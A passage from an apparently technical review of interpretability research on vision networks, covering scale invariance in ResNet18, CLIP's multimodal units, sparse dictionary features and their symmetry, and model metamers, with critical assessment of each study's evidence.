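Unlike most later networks, InceptionV1 has no direct path around each block of layers. In ResNet18, a small convolutional network, the block's input travels along this path and is added to the block's output, number by number. The running sum is called the residual stream. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, found that the sum may mostly keep the feature from the input, mostly replace it with a new one, or mix the two.

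*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) proposes that some of these mixtures make a unit invariant to size. If a unit's input responds to small spots and the block's own output responds to large ones, their sum responds to both. For example, if small spots give 1.0 at the input and 0 at the block's own output, and large spots give 0 and 0.9, the sum is 1.0 for small spots and 0.9 for large ones.

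To find such units, Longon synthesised one image that most activated each unit's input and another that most activated the block's own output. Doubling the size of the input's preferred image had to increase the block's own output. The summed responses to the two images also had to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other. Four of the seven blocks tested contained units that met both conditions. An early block had 6 of 64, the next had 2 of 128, and two middle blocks had 23 of 128 and 46 of 256, or 18 percent each. Their preferred images included cylinders at particular angles, a spotted texture and a complex curve, each in a small and a large version.

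These conditions are fairly lenient. Any increase after doubling counts, and a polysemantic unit with two unrelated preferences could sometimes pass. The count would be more informative if compared with a chance level, such as the number of units that pass when the large image comes from a different unit. Longon acknowledges that the test uses only synthesised images. The test also covers only two sizes, so it doesn't show how units respond to sizes in between.

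Longon then tested whether the network uses these units to recognise enlarged objects. In each of the two middle blocks, he replaced each passing unit's activation with its average, which removed the information it carried about the image. He did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen units that had not passed, ten times per block. He measured accuracy on the ImageNet photographs at normal size and at five larger sizes, and divided the accuracy without the scale-invariant units by the accuracy without the random ones. For example, if both accuracies were 60 percent at normal size, but enlargement reduced the first to 49 percent and the second to 50 percent, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.98. A lower ratio after enlargement means that removing the scale-invariant units does more harm when objects are larger than usual.

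The ratio did fall at every enlargement in both blocks. Longon describes the effect as small and shows its size only in a graph. Part of it may come from how he chose the random units. To make sure the scale-invariant units were not simply more useful in general, he kept only random sets that did at least about as much damage as they did at normal size. But sets chosen for doing unusual damage in one condition tend to do less in another, through regression to the mean, and that alone would lower the ratio after enlargement. Enlarging a photograph also cut off its edges, so the network lost background and parts of objects at the same time.

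Some connections in the monkey's visual system skip an area, and Longon suggests they could carry responses to small versions of a feature directly to later areas. If so, size-tolerant neurons in those later areas should respond sooner to small objects than to large ones.

### CLIP's multimodal units

The best-known example of a highly invariant unit came from CLIP, OpenAI's image-text network. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined a convolutional version in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. According to OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, one unit responded to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers compared it to the concept cell that responded to Halle Berry's face and name. Like some concept cells, the unit responded to associated things, not just to different views of one thing.

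Most units in this network seemed easy to interpret, but Goh and colleagues relied mainly on the images that activated each unit most, which don't show what activates it more weakly. They noted that some units activate moderately for one kind of image and strongly for another. Not every concept had its own unit. CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city.

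Responding to both written symbols and the objects they stand for also made the network easy to fool. A unit associated with money responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied transformer versions of CLIP. They measured what each unit contributes to the output through later attention layers, rather than what activates it. Each unit made a significant contribution for fewer than 2 percent of images. Its effect had nearly the same direction every time in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, so the researchers could describe it with a short list of phrases. Many lists mixed unrelated things. One unit's list included stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the folds on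 a bullmastiff's neck. The Spider-Man unit is therefore a poor guide to what a typical unit in CLIP does, although these results don't directly contradict Goh and colleagues, who used a different architecture and method.

Gandelsman and colleagues also found a problem with silencing units. When they replaced all the activations in one layer with averages, the network still classified 52.3 percent of the ImageNet photographs correctly. When they removed only the layer's contribution through later attention, accuracy fell to 29.6 percent. The first operation is more drastic but reduced accuracy less, because later layers could compensate. A network may therefore rely on a unit in normal use even if silencing it has little effect.

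### Circuits in vision transformers

InceptionV1 and ResNet18 are old, small convolutional networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues said they had only anecdotal evidence that other networks learn the same features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides better evidence for simple features. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer of three vision transformers, and labelled 6,600 of them by hand. In blind ratings, people consistently found the features easier to interpret than single units.

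In a transformer trained with labels, the researchers found curve detectors that together covered all angles. They traced how one of them arises, with colour borders combining into lines and lines into curves, as in InceptionV1. Another feature, in a later layer, responded to the foreheads of many different animals. But an early corner detector responded to a corner only when it fell inside one of the image's patches, not when it straddled a border between them. A convolutional network would mostly avoid this defect because it applies the same filter at closely spaced positions.

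The extracted features also explained more of the network's behaviour than single units did. The researchers kept only a selected set of features or units active and measured how much of the network's preference for the correct class remained, averaged over sets of different sizes. The transformer trained with labels retained 94.1 percent with features and 61.4 percent with units, while CLIP retained 82.3 percent and 32.4 percent. However, the method averages each feature's activation over all patches, which discards the kind of spatial detail that made the dog-head circuit convincing.

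Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, instead trace connections between a transformer's components. They take a photograph of, say, a zebra, and a copy in which software has replaced the animal with plausible background. They replace the signal in one connection at a time with the signal from the edited copy, and discard the connection if the score for "zebra" hardly changes. The remaining connections form a circuit for recognising zebras. The same approach identified connections through which written words mislead CLIP, and weakening the influence of those connections made the network harder to fool.

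A circuit for recognising zebras may not explain how the network recognises them from different sides. A researcher could study that by replacing the zebra-free copy with another view of the same zebra and looking for the point where swapping the signals stops making a difference. This would be slow with some current methods. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), finding circuits still takes substantial human effort, which makes them hard to evaluate quantitatively.

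*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) comes closer to a mechanism for handling changes of pose. In an attention layer, the output is $AV$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and each row of $V$ contains the information that one part of the input passes on. If rotating the input leaves $A$ unchanged and turns $V$ into $VR$, where $R$ is a rotation, the output becomes

$$A(VR) = (AV)R.$$

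The layer is then equivariant. The invariant weights determine where information goes, while the information itself still includes the pose. In transformers trained to predict which way each part of a surface faces, the attention weights were nearly invariant.

The evidence about $V$ is less direct. The researchers measured whether $VV^{\top}$, the table of dot products between its rows, stayed the same. Replacing $V$ with $VR$ should leave the table unchanged, because $VR(VR)^{\top} = VRR^{\top}V^{\top} = VV^{\top}$, and the table did stay nearly the same. But it would also stay the same if each input needed a different $R$, whereas equivariance in the useful sense requires one rule for all inputs. The task also differed from recognising objects in photographs, because the correct answer had to turn with the object, whereas an object's name should stay the same when the object turns.

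## Reading features found by sparse dictionaries

Polysemantic units make more sense if a network stores its features along directions that run across several units. In a layer with two units, for example, each image is a point on a plane, and three features could have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit gives −0.5 for both the second and the third feature, so its output doesn't distinguish them. A weighted sum of the two units along the second feature's direction gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for either of the others. Setting negative results to zero then gives a detector that responds only to the second feature.

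This fits three features into two units, but it works only if the features rarely occur together. When two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are present, they cancel out. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the general idea as the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units by letting the directions overlap.

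### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from a layer's activations, without labels. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number for each entry in a dictionary:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_e(h - b) + b_e).$$

Here $W_e$ contains learned weights, and $b$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. The decoder gives each entry $i$ a vector $d_i$, which is a direction in the layer, and rebuilds the activations from these vectors:

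$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the entries, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The vectors $d_i$ have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the vectors to match.

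In the two-unit layer, rebuilding the second feature from the two units separately adds 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 to the penalty, while using a single entry along the feature's own direction adds only 1. The penalty therefore favours directions that often occur on their own. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries.

Researchers usually name a dictionary entry by looking at the images that activate it most, which carries the same risks as naming single units this way. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) treat entries only as candidate features in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, because entries can differ between training runs, one feature can be split across several entries, and one entry can combine several features.

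### One vector for each rotation

An ordinary dictionary might contain a dozen features for curves at different orientations without marking them as a family. Olah and colleagues had to find such families by hand. Gorton (2024) automated the search in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* by adapting the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues. A crosscoder is a dictionary that describes several layers at once and gives each feature a separate decoder vector for each layer. Gorton replaced the layers with transformed copies of the image.

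Each photograph had 32 versions: 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and their mirror images. Gorton ran them all through InceptionV1 as far as mixed3b, the last of its early layers. At ten positions in each photograph, favouring those with strong activations, Gorton recorded the activations for the original and for the matching point in every other version. The encoder receives only the activations for the original, and from these the decoder has to predict all 32:

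$$\hat a(gI) = b_g + \sum_i f_i(I)\, d_{i,g}.$$

Here $I$ is the photograph, $g$ is a transformation, $f_i(I)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_{i,g}$ is that feature's vector for $g$. Each feature has one activation but 32 vectors, which describe how the network's response to it changes as the image turns.

To see how to read the vectors, suppose a layer has four units, one each for curves that bulge up, right, down and left. A round spot activates all four a little, and a straight line activates two opposite ones.

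| Feature | Original | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Curve | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Line | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) |

The spot's vectors are equal, so the layer's response to it is invariant to quarter turns. The curve's numbers move along by one unit with each turn, so the response is equivariant. The line's vector changes after a quarter turn but returns to its original values after a half turn, so the response is invariant to half turns only. For all three features, a quarter turn moves every number one place along.

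A second curve entry might start at (0, 1, 0, 0), and its row would be the first curve's row starting one step later. Gorton therefore compares each pair of features under every rotation or reflection of one of them and keeps the highest cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two curve entries score 1, so they count as one family.

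On mixed3b, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families already known from hand inspection. Within a cluster of dents and corners, the features ranged gradually from angular to curved. Gorton also plotted the similarities between the vectors of three individual features. The curve detectors' vectors matched only after a full turn, while a line detector's vectors also matched after a half turn, as in the table.

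The evidence for the clusters is weaker than it looks. Gorton reports that an ordinary sparse autoencoder separated the families less clearly, but Gorton compared its features by plain cosine similarity, without trying rotations. A measure that ignores orientation will group rotated copies from any dictionary, so some of the improvement may be due to the measure rather than the dictionary. Gorton also judged the clusters by eye and did not report how many features were invariant.

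Another limitation of cosine similarity is that it ignores vector length. If turning the image upside down shrank a feature's vector to a tenth of its length without changing its direction, the plot would show perfect invariance even though the network's response was much weaker.

### One matrix for all features

A group crosscoder needs a lot of vectors. With 10,000 features and 32 transformations, it stores 320,000 of them. If one rule really does cover every feature, most of these are redundant. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, replace them with a single matrix $M$ that describes how the whole layer changes when the image turns by one step. After $p$ steps,

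$$a(g^p I) \approx M^p a(I),$$

and a feature with vector $d_i$ has the vector $M^p d_i$. In the table, $M$ is the rule that moves every number one place along. A second matrix handles mirror images.

Erdogan and Lucic train the sparse autoencoder to give the same entries or the same reconstruction however the image is turned, and separately fit the matrix $M$ directly to the network's activations. To judge $M$, they compare it with the assumption that turning the image changes nothing. The scores below are for quarter turns, and a score of 1 is a perfect prediction. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the "no change" error that the matrix removes.

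| Network and images | No change | One matrix | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, geometric shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet, geometric shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Convolutional network trained on galaxies, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Vision transformer trained on blood cells, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The activations of the small network, which had learned only to reproduce pictures of shapes, changed a great deal, and one matrix accounted for almost all of the change. In the three larger networks, the activations changed much less, and one matrix accounted for between a third and two-thirds of the change. Erdogan and Lucic state that on the shapes, a learned matrix explains more than 97 percent of the variance caused by rotation in every network. For the transformer, that figure overstates the matrix's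 contribution, because assuming no change at all already scores 0.95.

The equivariant dictionaries were more useful than the alternatives, including group crosscoders, for training classifiers to recognise shapes, types of galaxy and types of blood cell, even though they often reconstructed the activations less accurately. The same thing happened in a simulation with up to 32 known features in 16 dimensions, where the equivariant dictionary found the true features better when they were crowded together. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

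Erdogan and Lucic trained the invariant entries to be invariant, so these entries are not evidence that the network is. An encoder can learn to undo a rotation that the network does not remove. The evidence about the network comes from $M$ and how far it differs from "no change".

### What different tasks use in DINOv2

Neither method starts from a task such as naming an object or judging its distance, but *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each dictionary entry contributes to a task. The paper trained a dictionary of 32,000 entries on DINOv2, using 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, with about eight entries active per patch on average. It required each entry's vector to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the entries more stable between training runs. It then took linear readouts for three tasks and calculated each entry's contribution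 by multiplying its average activation by its weight in the readout, so an entry with an average activation of 0.2 and a weight of 3 contributes 0.6.

The tasks often had few important entries in common. Classification used the widest range of entries. For segmentation, which assigns every patch to an object or surface, the 50 most important entries were all active along the edges of objects. For depth estimation, Fel and colleagues found three main families of entries, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows, and to changes between sharp and blurred or plain and textured regions. They identified these families by removing one kind of cue at a time from the images, for instance by blurring away the shadows.

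Classification also used some odd entries that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features. One of the most important entries for rabbits is active all over the picture except on the rabbit. This activity disappears when the experimenter removes the rabbit, so the entry is not a background detector. Information about the rabbit has spread to patches that show only grass.

This division resembles the code DiCarlo and Cox proposed, in which identity and pose lie along different directions. The resemblance is suggestive at best, since scene depth is not object pose. The calculation shows what a readout added to DINOv2 can use, which may differ from what DINOv2's own later layers use.

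Some findings fit poorly with the idea of sparse, nearly independent directions. Three dictionary entries were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch lay on the left, right or bottom of the image. Others came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black. The vectors were also more similar to each other than random vectors would be. Fel and colleagues suggest that each patch might be better described as a mixture of typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. A feature would then be a region around an example, and reading along a single direction would only approximate it.

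### One object, many entries

The most serious problem for studying invariance is that a dictionary can split one object into several entries even if the network does not. Suppose the network represents every view of a cup by a direction $c$, and adds a second direction $s$, at right angles to it, when the handle is visible from the side. A dictionary with separate entries for $c$ and $s$ represents the side view with an activation of 1 for each, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single entry for "cup from the side", along $c + s$, needs an activation of only $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41, so the penalty is lower. With this entry in the dictionary, the general "cup" entry has an activation of 1 for the front view and 0 for the side view. It therefore looks tuned to one view, although the network's cup direction is present in both.

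This is called absorption. Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that absorption follows from the training objective, because an optimal dictionary has no entry that is active only when another entry is also active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related effect, in which a dictionary has one entry for "red triangle" instead of separate entries for "red" and "triangle".

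Representing 100 objects seen from 12 angles would take 1,200 dictionary entries if each entry combined an object with an angle, but 112 if objects and angles had separate entries. Only a large dictionary has room for the combined entries, so the number of view-invariant features a researcher finds may depend on the dictionary size they chose.

A smoothly turning object raises the same question in another form, because its activations may trace a curve and not a set of separate points. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of entries among features. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and leaves an error $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ entries, the best division minimises

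$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i).$$

An extra entry should go wherever it reduces this sum most. A common object whose appearance changes a lot as it turns could therefore get many entries, each covering a short stretch of the curve. The model assumes that different features never share directions and that absorption does not occur, so it indicates the tendency but not actual numbers.

Dictionary entries can also fragment an object within a single image. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that in vision transformers, different entries often describe neighbouring patches of the same region, and the area where an entry is active has holes inside the object. The paper's explanation is that ordinary training treats neighbouring patches as if their contents were unrelated.

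A researcher who suspects absorption can measure the activations along the cup entry's decoder vector instead of using the entry's own activation. In the example, this gives 1 for both the front and the side. Training several dictionaries of different sizes would also help, because invariance that appears in only one of them may be an artifact of that dictionary.

### Where a feature is active and what causes it

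The "Elsewhere" features show that an entry can be active on patches that do not contain the thing it responds to. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studied how common this is in a transformer version of CLIP by tracing each activation back through the attention layers to estimate which patches contributed to it. One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. The patches that caused the activation showed spilled pills, and the feature was active only when the picture also contained a frowning face.

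To check the method, they started with a blank image and added the original image's patches one at a time, highest-ranked first. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by estimated contribution than when they ranked them by how active the feature was there. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, but this affects both rankings.

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match what caused the feature to activate. They found few before layer 9, all tied to the extra token that summarises the whole image. The share peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22. With only 100 features, sampling uncertainty alone puts that share between about 8 and 22 percent, and they acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

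Features found by sparse dictionaries could easily make a test of invariance misleading. If a feature labeled "cup" stays active while a cup turns on a table, it may be responding to the cup or to the table. The experimenter has to change the background separately to find out which.

### Whether people can interpret the features

Dictionary features scored higher than single units in earlier interpretability ratings, but they may not be equally clear in every network. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared six vision transformers, two trained with labels and four foundation models (large networks trained for general use). Each feature in their study is an entry in a sparse autoencoder trained on the network's final representation, so the results don't cover single units or earlier layers.

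Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and a synthesised image. They then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. A score of 50 on this pointing test is chance. The heatmaps came from covering random parts of each image and measuring the effect, which largely avoids the problem that Han and colleagues describe. In a second test, people described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people.

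| Network | Training | Pointing score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | self-supervised | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised | 71 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of matching size, and people also agreed less in their written descriptions of these models' features. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features. This is a reason for caution about the names researchers give DINOv2's features, even when those names seem natural.

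Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to the way foundation models are trained. That may be right, but the gap depends on a single supervised network, ViT-B. The smaller supervised network, ViT-S, scored about the same as CLIP and DINOv3, and the difference between the two supervised networks is nearly as large as the difference between ViT-B and CLIP. The choice of features could also favour supervised networks, because Colin and colleagues trained the dictionaries on ImageNet and selected the features that contributed most to predicting its labels.

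Across the six networks, features were easier to interpret when small regions of the image caused them (interpretability had a correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score). Accuracy on standard tasks did not predict interpretability, although six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Rotation in depth

The work on group crosscoders and equivariant autoencoders rotates only flat images, as does the test in *IRIS* (2026), which uses striped patterns to measure how dictionary features in vision transformers respond to orientation. A non-exhaustive literature search in October 2026 found no study that tested dictionary features while an object turned in depth. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) covers a similar subject, but applies a sparse autoencoder to a network that processes three-dimensional shapes, not photographs. Lilova and colleagues used photographs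 of objects from different angles, but compared ordinary activations rather than dictionary features.

The experiment looks feasible. A researcher could photograph many objects on a turntable, run the photographs through a network with an existing dictionary, and plot each entry's activation against the angle. The photographs would need to be chosen carefully, because Dorrell found that real dictionaries meet the conditions for optimality on their training data but increasingly fail to meet them as the test data become less similar. If that holds for vision networks, an entry might stop responding to a cup on a bare turntable for reasons unrelated to the angle.

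A crosscoder with one decoder vector for each viewing angle would be the more direct test, since it needs only matched photographs, not an operation that turns one into another. It would still have trouble with the two white cups that differ only at the back, because from the front view the decoder could only predict an average of a back with a logo and a back without one.

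## Images synthesised to show what a network ignores

A turntable experiment tests one kind of invariance, chosen in advance. Photographs of a turning cup will not show whether a network also ignores something nobody thought to vary, such as the exact position of the stripes in a pattern. Researchers can look for such unknown invariances by synthesising images for that purpose.

The basic technique is activation maximisation. It starts from an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter one unit's activation. It then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this up to about a thousand times. The network's weights stay fixed. Most versions include a term that favours natural-looking images, because otherwise the result tends to look like fine-grained noise.

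Activation maximisation produces a single preferred image, which can mislead in the same ways as the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, illustrate the problem using complex cells in V1. In a realistic model of such a cell, the response to stripes of its preferred orientation stays above 80 percent of its maximum wherever the light and dark bars fall, but one position gives a slightly stronger response than the rest. The method finds that peak and returns one striped patch. It returns the same kind of patch for a simple cell, which lacks this tolerance. Starting again from different noise helped little, since four of six attempts on the complex cell ended at the same image.

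### A set of images instead of one

Cadena and colleagues therefore optimise several images together. Each image has to activate the unit strongly, and each has to differ from all the others. For images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they maximise

$$\sum_i y(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $y$ is the unit's activation, $P$ is the probability of the image according to a model of natural images, $d$ is the distance between two images, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The last term counts only the two most similar images in the set, because the average over all pairs can be the same for a set with duplicates as for an evenly varied one. For example, six striped patches could form two groups of three identical copies, with the bars of one group shifted by half a cycle (180 degrees). These patches differ by 108 degrees on average, the same as six patches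 spaced evenly around the cycle, but the smallest difference is 0 degrees in the first set and 60 in the second.

A larger $\lambda$ gives more varied images but lower activations. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues tried a series of values and kept the largest that held the average activation above 90 percent of the maximum. The resulting images show how much the input can vary while the unit loses, on average, no more than a tenth of its activation.

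They applied this to early layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In a layer with 256 units, the smallest distance within a set could grow by at least a factor of 2, and by a factor of 100 for some units. Units in a network with the same architecture but random weights were much less tolerant, so VGG-19 must have acquired this invariance in training.

The sets revealed two kinds of unit, which Cadena and colleagues call texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the background's colour and wherever the lines fell, as long as they had roughly the right spacing. One shape detector responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view, and tolerated changes in the circle's size and colour but not its location.

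They made the comparison more exact by scoring units separately for texture and shape. For texture, they synthesised an image twice as wide as the unit's field of view and checked whether every part of it activated the unit. For shape, they averaged pairs of images from the set, pixel by pixel. Averaging two circles in the same place leaves something like a circle, but averaging two grids whose lines fall in different places destroys the grid. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other.

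ResNet-50 learned from the same photographs and classifies them with comparable accuracy, but its early layers had almost no texture detectors of this kind. Two networks can therefore recognise the same objects using features that are invariant to different things. A single preferred image for each unit would not have shown this difference. The comparison covers only early layers, so it doesn't show how much the later ones differ.

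The method can also miss invariances, because $d$ compares activations in the previous layer rather than pixels. If a change does not affect those activations, two images that differ only in that way have a distance of zero, and including both does not improve the search's result. The sets therefore mainly show the invariance that a unit adds to that of the previous layer.

### How to make a metamer

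A single unit's activation may stay the same when a change to the image alters other activations in its layer. For example, a unit that computes the maximum of the four cup units would respond the same way whatever the cup's angle. To find out which changes leave a whole stage of a network unaffected, a researcher has to synthesise an image that produces the same activations as the original throughout that stage. Such an image is called a metamer. The term comes from the study of colour, where two physically different lights are metamers if they produce the same response in the eye and so look identical.

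Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, pass a reference photograph through a network and record its activations $A$ at one stage. They then take an image of random noise, whose activations are $A'$, and adjust its pixels over 24,000 steps to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

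Suppose an image has only two pixels and the stage computes only their sum. The reference photograph is (3, 1), so the target is 4. The procedure starts from noise, (0.5, 0.9), whose sum is 1.4. Raising either pixel has the same effect on the sum, so the procedure raises both by 1.3 and ends at (1.8, 2.2). The sum now matches the reference, but the pixels still differ by 0.4, as they did in the noise, because the sum does not depend on their difference. What a real network's stage registers and what it ignores do not separate so cleanly, but the synthesised image similarly comes to match the photograph in what the stage registers and can stay random in the rest.

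The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues accept a metamer only if it passes two checks. Its activations must resemble those of the reference photograph far more than chance would allow on three measures of similarity, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training images. The network must also give both images the same label. Very few images pass the first check and fail the second. This is expected because each stage computes its output only from the stage before, so a close match at one stage carries through to all later ones. Earlier stages generally respond differently to the two images.

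People then try to recognise the metamer, and if they cannot, the stage must be ignoring something they use to recognise objects. Feather and colleagues ask people to name the category rather than judge whether two images look the same, because people can spot differences that are irrelevant to recognising an object.

Passing the test proves little, because a network that copied its input unchanged would pass perfectly. Its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. A failure doesn't show which invariances are responsible, or whether the stage ignores a particular property such as a cup's pose. A researcher can check for invariance to pose more easily by comparing the stage's activations for two views of the cup.

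### People cannot recognise late-stage metamers

Feather and colleagues made metamers from 400 photographs, 25 for each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. Each participant saw each photograph in only one form, either intact or as a metamer from one stage, so that nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original. Participants chose the right category for about 89 percent or more of the intact photographs.

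The main comparison covered ten networks, with about 20 participants for each group of five. The first five, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, were trained on ImageNet. The other five were trained on larger collections and included two versions of CLIP and a large vision transformer. Metamers from early stages looked much like the photographs, and people recognised them. People's recognition fell from stage to stage, nearly to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The wrong answers for late stages followed no detectable pattern, so people were not consistently seeing some other object. The networks recognised these images as well as they recognised the photographs.

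Four self-supervised networks gave similar results, so training with labels does not explain the failure, although some of the four had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages. Reliance on surface texture does not explain it either. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, which makes a network depend more on shape. These networks' metamers were no easier to recognise than those of ordinary networks. HMAX and two networks trained to recognise spoken words produced analogous results, so the problem is not confined to modern networks or to vision.

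### Training that makes metamers more recognisable

Adversarial training did make metamers easier for people to recognise. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to alter a network's label. Adversarial training generates such changes throughout training and teaches the network to give the correct label despite them. Feather and colleagues tested five networks trained this way, and people recognised the metamers of all five significantly better than those of standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and even the improved scores overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because people chose from only 16 icons and could succeed with badly distorted images.

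The network's new resistance to adversarial examples does not necessarily explain why its metamers are more recognisable, because the two properties are logically separate. An adversarial example is a pair of images that people treat as the same and the network treats as different, whereas an unrecognisable metamer is the reverse. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was only 0.31, which was not significant, though 25 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

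Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted adversarial examples about equally well. One smooths its activations before each layer that skips positions, so that fine detail does not turn into false patterns. The other begins with fixed filters and random noise that imitate V1. The smoothing version had much more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but this advantage had largely disappeared by the last stages.

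Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks. Both people and the other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet-50, while the other networks recognised those from adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 stages of visual networks, the correlation between recognition by people and average recognition by other networks was at least 0.86.

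That correlation partly reflects depth. Early-stage metamers resemble photographs and are easy for both people and networks to recognise, while late-stage ones are hard for both, so the correlation would be substantial even if networks could not predict which of two late stages people would find harder. The failure of other networks to recognise ResNet-50's metamers is better evidence for the main conclusion, that much of what a late stage ignores is specific to one network and not required by the task. If classifying photographs required ignoring these differences, the other networks would ignore them too and recognise the metamers.

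### Metamers for several networks at once

If each network has its own invariances, an image that matches the activations of several networks should retain more of what they have in common. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by adjusting an image for ten steps to match one network's activations, then for ten steps to match the next, cycling repeatedly through a set of networks. One set contained four convolutional networks, another contained four vision transformers, and two more contained adversarially trained versions, which they call robust. They matched activations at 20, 50 and 80 percent of each network's depth.

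Late-stage metamers from both convolutional sets stayed recognisable, unlike those from a single network. Late-stage images from the standard transformers looked unnatural and were not recognisable. The robust transformers produced natural-looking images that scored low on recognition. Lukas and colleagues report average accuracies of 48 percent for early stages, 55 percent for middle stages and 42 percent for late stages. In most previous experiments, late-stage metamers scored below 20 percent.

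Lukas and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have more human-like metamers than transformers. Their evidence is thin because the recognition scores came from about 25 other networks, not from people. Those networks scored only 48 percent on the early-stage images, which Lukas and colleagues describe as recognisable, and they note that small irregularities can mislead a network when the object remains obvious to a person. People might also have done well on the robust transformers' natural-looking images.

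A recognisable joint metamer is also weaker evidence about each network than it may seem. In the two-pixel example, suppose a second network computes the first pixel plus twice the second, so its output for the reference (3, 1) is 5. The only image that gives 4 in the first network and 5 in the second is (3, 1) itself. The joint metamer is therefore a perfect copy of the reference, even though many other images would match it in either network alone. Because matching several networks always adds constraints, a recognisable joint metamer shows that the networks ignore different things, but not that any one of them ignores only what people ignore.

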